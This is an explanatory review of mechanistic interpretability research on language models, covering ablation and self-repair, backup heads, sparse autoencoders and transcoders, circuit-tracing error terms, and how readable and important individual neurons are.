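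Misra and Agrawal average each layer's score over many random choices of bit-width for the earlier layers, and discourage bit allocations that leave layers at the lowest bit-width. At their tightest budget, this gave a perplexity of 10.70, compared with 12.43 for an earlier method. Measuring scores in an already compressed model and limiting how far any layer can be compressed seems a sensible way to treat layers unequally. Developers should also compare the result with uniform compression at the same total size, using the best rounding method available. At 4 bits or more, or at up to about 50% sparsity, uniform compression often does as well.

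## What does an important component reveal about how the model works?

If removing a part ruins a model's answers, the model depends on that part, at least under that kind of removal. The damage alone does not show that the part performs the lost function, or that no other part performs it.

As an invented example, a model with three parts judges whether statements are true. Part A outputs 1 for every statement. Parts B and C each output 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The model's score is A × (B + C). It answers "true" if the score is positive and "false" if it is negative, and it guesses if it is zero.

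| Change | Score for a true statement | Score for a false statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| A set to zero | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A fixed at its average | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| B set to zero | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| B and C set to zero | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The model needs A, but only for a constant that carries no information about the statement. B distinguishes true statements from false ones, but the model can do without it because C does the same job. Massive activations resemble A. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-2 failed without them but worked normally when they were fixed at their average.

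Each claim therefore needs its own test. Removing a part tests whether the model needs it. To test whether it performs a function, we can insert its output from a different prompt and see whether the answer changes to match. In the example, inserting B's and C's outputs for a false statement turns "true" into "false", while inserting A's changes nothing. The claim that a function is located in only one place is the hardest to establish, because other parts may already perform it or start to once the first part is removed.

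### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a model responds when it loses a part. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward part at a time with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the part's importance in two ways:

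- The direct effect is how much the part's own addition to the residual stream raises the score of the model's top token, with every other part's output held fixed.
- The total effect is how much that score falls when later parts can respond to the removal.

In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of removing a part was smaller than its direct effect, although we would expect it to be larger because removal also deprives later parts of their usual input. Later parts changed their outputs in ways that offset the loss, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. In one example, removing the attention part of layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention part of layer 20.

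Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

Some of the compensation came from later attention parts that contributed more. The rest came from late feed-forward parts that normally lower the top token's score but lowered it less once the attention part was no longer raising it. At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from these feed-forward parts.

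The same measurement can mean different things under the two mechanisms. Suppose an attention part adds 2.0 to a token's score and a later feed-forward part always subtracts 70% of that, or 1.4. Removing the attention part removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.6, which is a fair measure of what the part added to the final output. Now suppose that nothing subtracts from the 2.0, but a backup adds 1.4 whenever the attention part is missing. The score again falls by 0.6, but the attention part normally contributes all 2.0, so removal clearly understates its role.

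### What compensates for a missing attention head?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads and tokens. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

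Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the rescaling of the final vector, not from other heads or neurons. Removing a head usually shortens this vector, so the model divides it by a smaller factor, which leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the removal,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, if the original score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The score falls by less than half the direct effect, even though no later part behaves differently.

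Heads can also have backups. GPT-2-small has three heads that normally write the right name on the Mary-and-John prompts. Removing all three lowers that name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a backup that does nothing in the intact model can look identical to an irrelevant head, whether judged by its activations, its slopes or the effect of removing it alone. The paper's method therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and ranks heads by the increase. This ranking placed a backup above a non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

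Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are not responding to damage at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of the core's true-or-false signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of another unit to the right verdict roughly followed a straight line:

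E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own = 1 and γ = −1. The unit then contributes 0 when the core is normal, 1 when the core's signal is removed and 2 when it is reversed. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, whereas a real switch's contribution would stay constant until some threshold. Someone who tested only the normal model and the removal could not see this difference, and the unit would look like a dormant backup switching on.

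Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65 to 91% of the variance at two strengths in between, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper for units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output weights, which suggests the response comes from fixed connections.

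This is good evidence that some self-repair needs no special emergency mechanism, but weaker evidence for their view that one explanation covers all self-repair. They selected units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so other units may behave differently. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so how much each mechanism contributes probably depends on the task and the part removed.

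Removing one component can also trigger several responses. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less. By the tenth removal, almost none of the suppression was left.

Patrawala and colleagues found that layers also oppose the layer just before them when nothing has been removed from the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The next layer almost completely cancelled some of the strongest directions in that contribution and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this. If they are right, some of the features a researcher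 finds in the residual stream after one layer will be gone after the next.

### Sparse autoencoders as approximations

Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a model, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better units. It is a small network that rewrites a vector c from the model as a sum of a few "features":

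c = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ + e

Each v is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one recognizable concept, and each β measures how strongly that concept is present. The autoencoder has many thousands of directions but usually uses fewer than 500 for any one vector. Training minimizes the leftover error e while keeping the number of active directions low.

A transcoder instead takes the input to a feed-forward part and predicts its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own activation function, so it is hard to trace how one feature produces another through a feed-forward part. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the whole part with readable features.

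Both tools are approximations, so we can measure their local error and their output damage. Researchers often insert the reconstruction into the model, without e, and report how much of the loss they "recover" compared with setting the vector to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zero − original loss)

This can make a poor reconstruction look good. If the loss is 2.0 originally, 12.0 with zeroing and 2.5 with the reconstruction, the score is 9.5 / 10, or 95%, even though the reconstruction has raised perplexity from 7.4 to 12.2. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single leading autoencoder usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate extrapolates from general scaling curves and concerns the autoencoders of 2024, but it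 shows how much worse a model can become despite a high recovery score.

A good reconstruction score also doesn't guarantee that different training runs will find similar features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when training used too little computing power, reconstruction could seem to have stopped improving while features from different runs were hardly more alike than random ones.

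### What the autoencoder leaves out

In 2024, Gurnee compared autoencoder errors with random errors of the same length. In every layer, the autoencoder's errors changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gurnee concluded that the errors are "pathological".

The comparison with random errors may make the autoencoder's errors look stranger than they are, because most random directions barely affect anything the model uses. An autoencoder's error is the difference between a real vector and its reconstruction, so it is more likely to lie along directions that carry information. A fairer test would use random errors concentrated in the same directions as the model's real vectors. If these did as much damage, the autoencoder's errors would not be pathological, but they would still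 be more harmful than their length suggests, much as rounding errors that delete part of the signal did more harm than noise.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original vector could predict about half of the autoencoder's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable half, and the paper suggests that the autoencoder itself introduces some of that half. If so, the error mixes missing content with artefacts, and a larger autoencoder might reduce only the missing content. Larger autoencoders also mostly had trouble reconstructing the same contexts as smaller ones.

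The missing content may be small and still determine the answer. In the three-coordinate example based on Hinostroza and colleagues' theorem, the stream after layer 2 is (1, 1, 100), and the first coordinate determines whether the answer is A or B. That coordinate accounts for only 0.01% of the vector's squared length, so an autoencoder that minimizes squared error with a limited number of features would reduce its error very little by keeping it.

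### Why circuit tracing keeps the errors

Anthropic (2025) uses features to trace circuits, the chains of steps by which a model produces a particular output. The method replaces the feed-forward parts with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and can write to several later ones. It then draws a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output.

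Small errors in each layer would accumulate, and the replacement could give a different answer from the model it is meant to explain. To prevent this, the method calculates the difference between the real and reconstructed outputs at every layer and token for the prompt under study, then adds it back as a constant. If a feed-forward part adds 10 in some direction and the features account for 8, the error term is 2. The total then matches the real output exactly, and the graph shows how much influence comes from the unexplained error terms.

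Error terms correct the output without explaining how the model produced it. If most of the influence on an answer passes through error terms, the graph explains little of that answer, however readable its features are. The error terms are also constants that are correct only for the original run. Suppose the error in that run was 2. When researchers switch off a feature to test the graph, the actual error might change to 1 or 5, but the stored constant stays at 2. Researchers therefore still need to run experiments on the original model.

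The cross-layer design may suit the corrections that Patrawala and colleagues observed, because one feature can include both what a layer writes and its removal by a later layer. An autoencoder trained on a single layer can't distinguish content that will last from content that the next layer will cancel.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had put less emphasis on decomposing models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

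### Can we read a single neuron?

Neurons have an advantage over learned features because their contributions add up to the feed-forward part's output with no error term. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits traced through neurons can be as sparse as those traced through autoencoder features. These circuits are useful only if people can understand the neurons, and several studies from late 2026 suggest that this is easier than most researchers had believed.

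In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks many odd combinations arise as neurons grow during training. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

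The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to sea voyages in general, and readers might disagree about whether that is a second job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text rarely mentions a neuron's subject. In a harder test,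 they removed a neuron and put back the activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could repair at best.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. It uses the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the final vector, averaged over many texts, and which tokens the change promotes. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks confusing if we consider only those inputs.

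A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This is less surprising because a neuron's output weights are fixed, so it can write different things for different inputs only by changing sign. The result shows that what a neuron writes usually has one understandable meaning in context, but not that the neuron has a single function across all contexts.

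Readable neurons also don't make a whole model easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% versus 37.9%), but a larger number of them (about 286,000 versus 14,000). In the model that Tigges and colleagues had tested, the share rose to about 18% once inneratom-ai included the neurons of an expert that is always active. These results concern how many neurons a model uses, so they don't contradict the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

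### Readable is not the same as important

A neuron can be easy to describe and still have almost no effect on the output. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promoted or suppressed words clearly about truth or falsehood, but in the normal model, some of these units had no effect on the verdict and others pushed against it. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so each can be easy to describe even though the model could do without it.

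Important neurons can also be hard to describe as concepts. The neuron that feeds the super weight in Llama-2-7B helps produce a nearly constant value at the first token, whatever the text is about. McGrath and colleagues argue that late feed-forward parts that cancel earlier contributions may also have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt, because they respond to the model's own computations.

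*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several tests for whether a unit has one meaning. A short description or a coherent set of inputs can make a unit easier to understand, but neither shows that it plays a single causal role in the model. This matters for the 90% estimate because a neuron could have one main job when judged by its description or inputs, but not when judged by its causal role.

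Still, readability and importance may be related in ordinary neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe it. Strong activations are therefore a sensible place to start, although we learn little from this about weak ones, which could matter in combination.

The core neurons in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment are readable and important, and their function can also be tested. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has one such neuron, in layer 18. Replacing its value with the value it takes for the opposite statement cut the model's combined preference for the right verdicts from 7.78 to 3.67. The neuron therefore carries information about whether the statement is true, unlike part A in the invented model. But the model still favoured the right verdict on average, so it must also get that information elsewhere.
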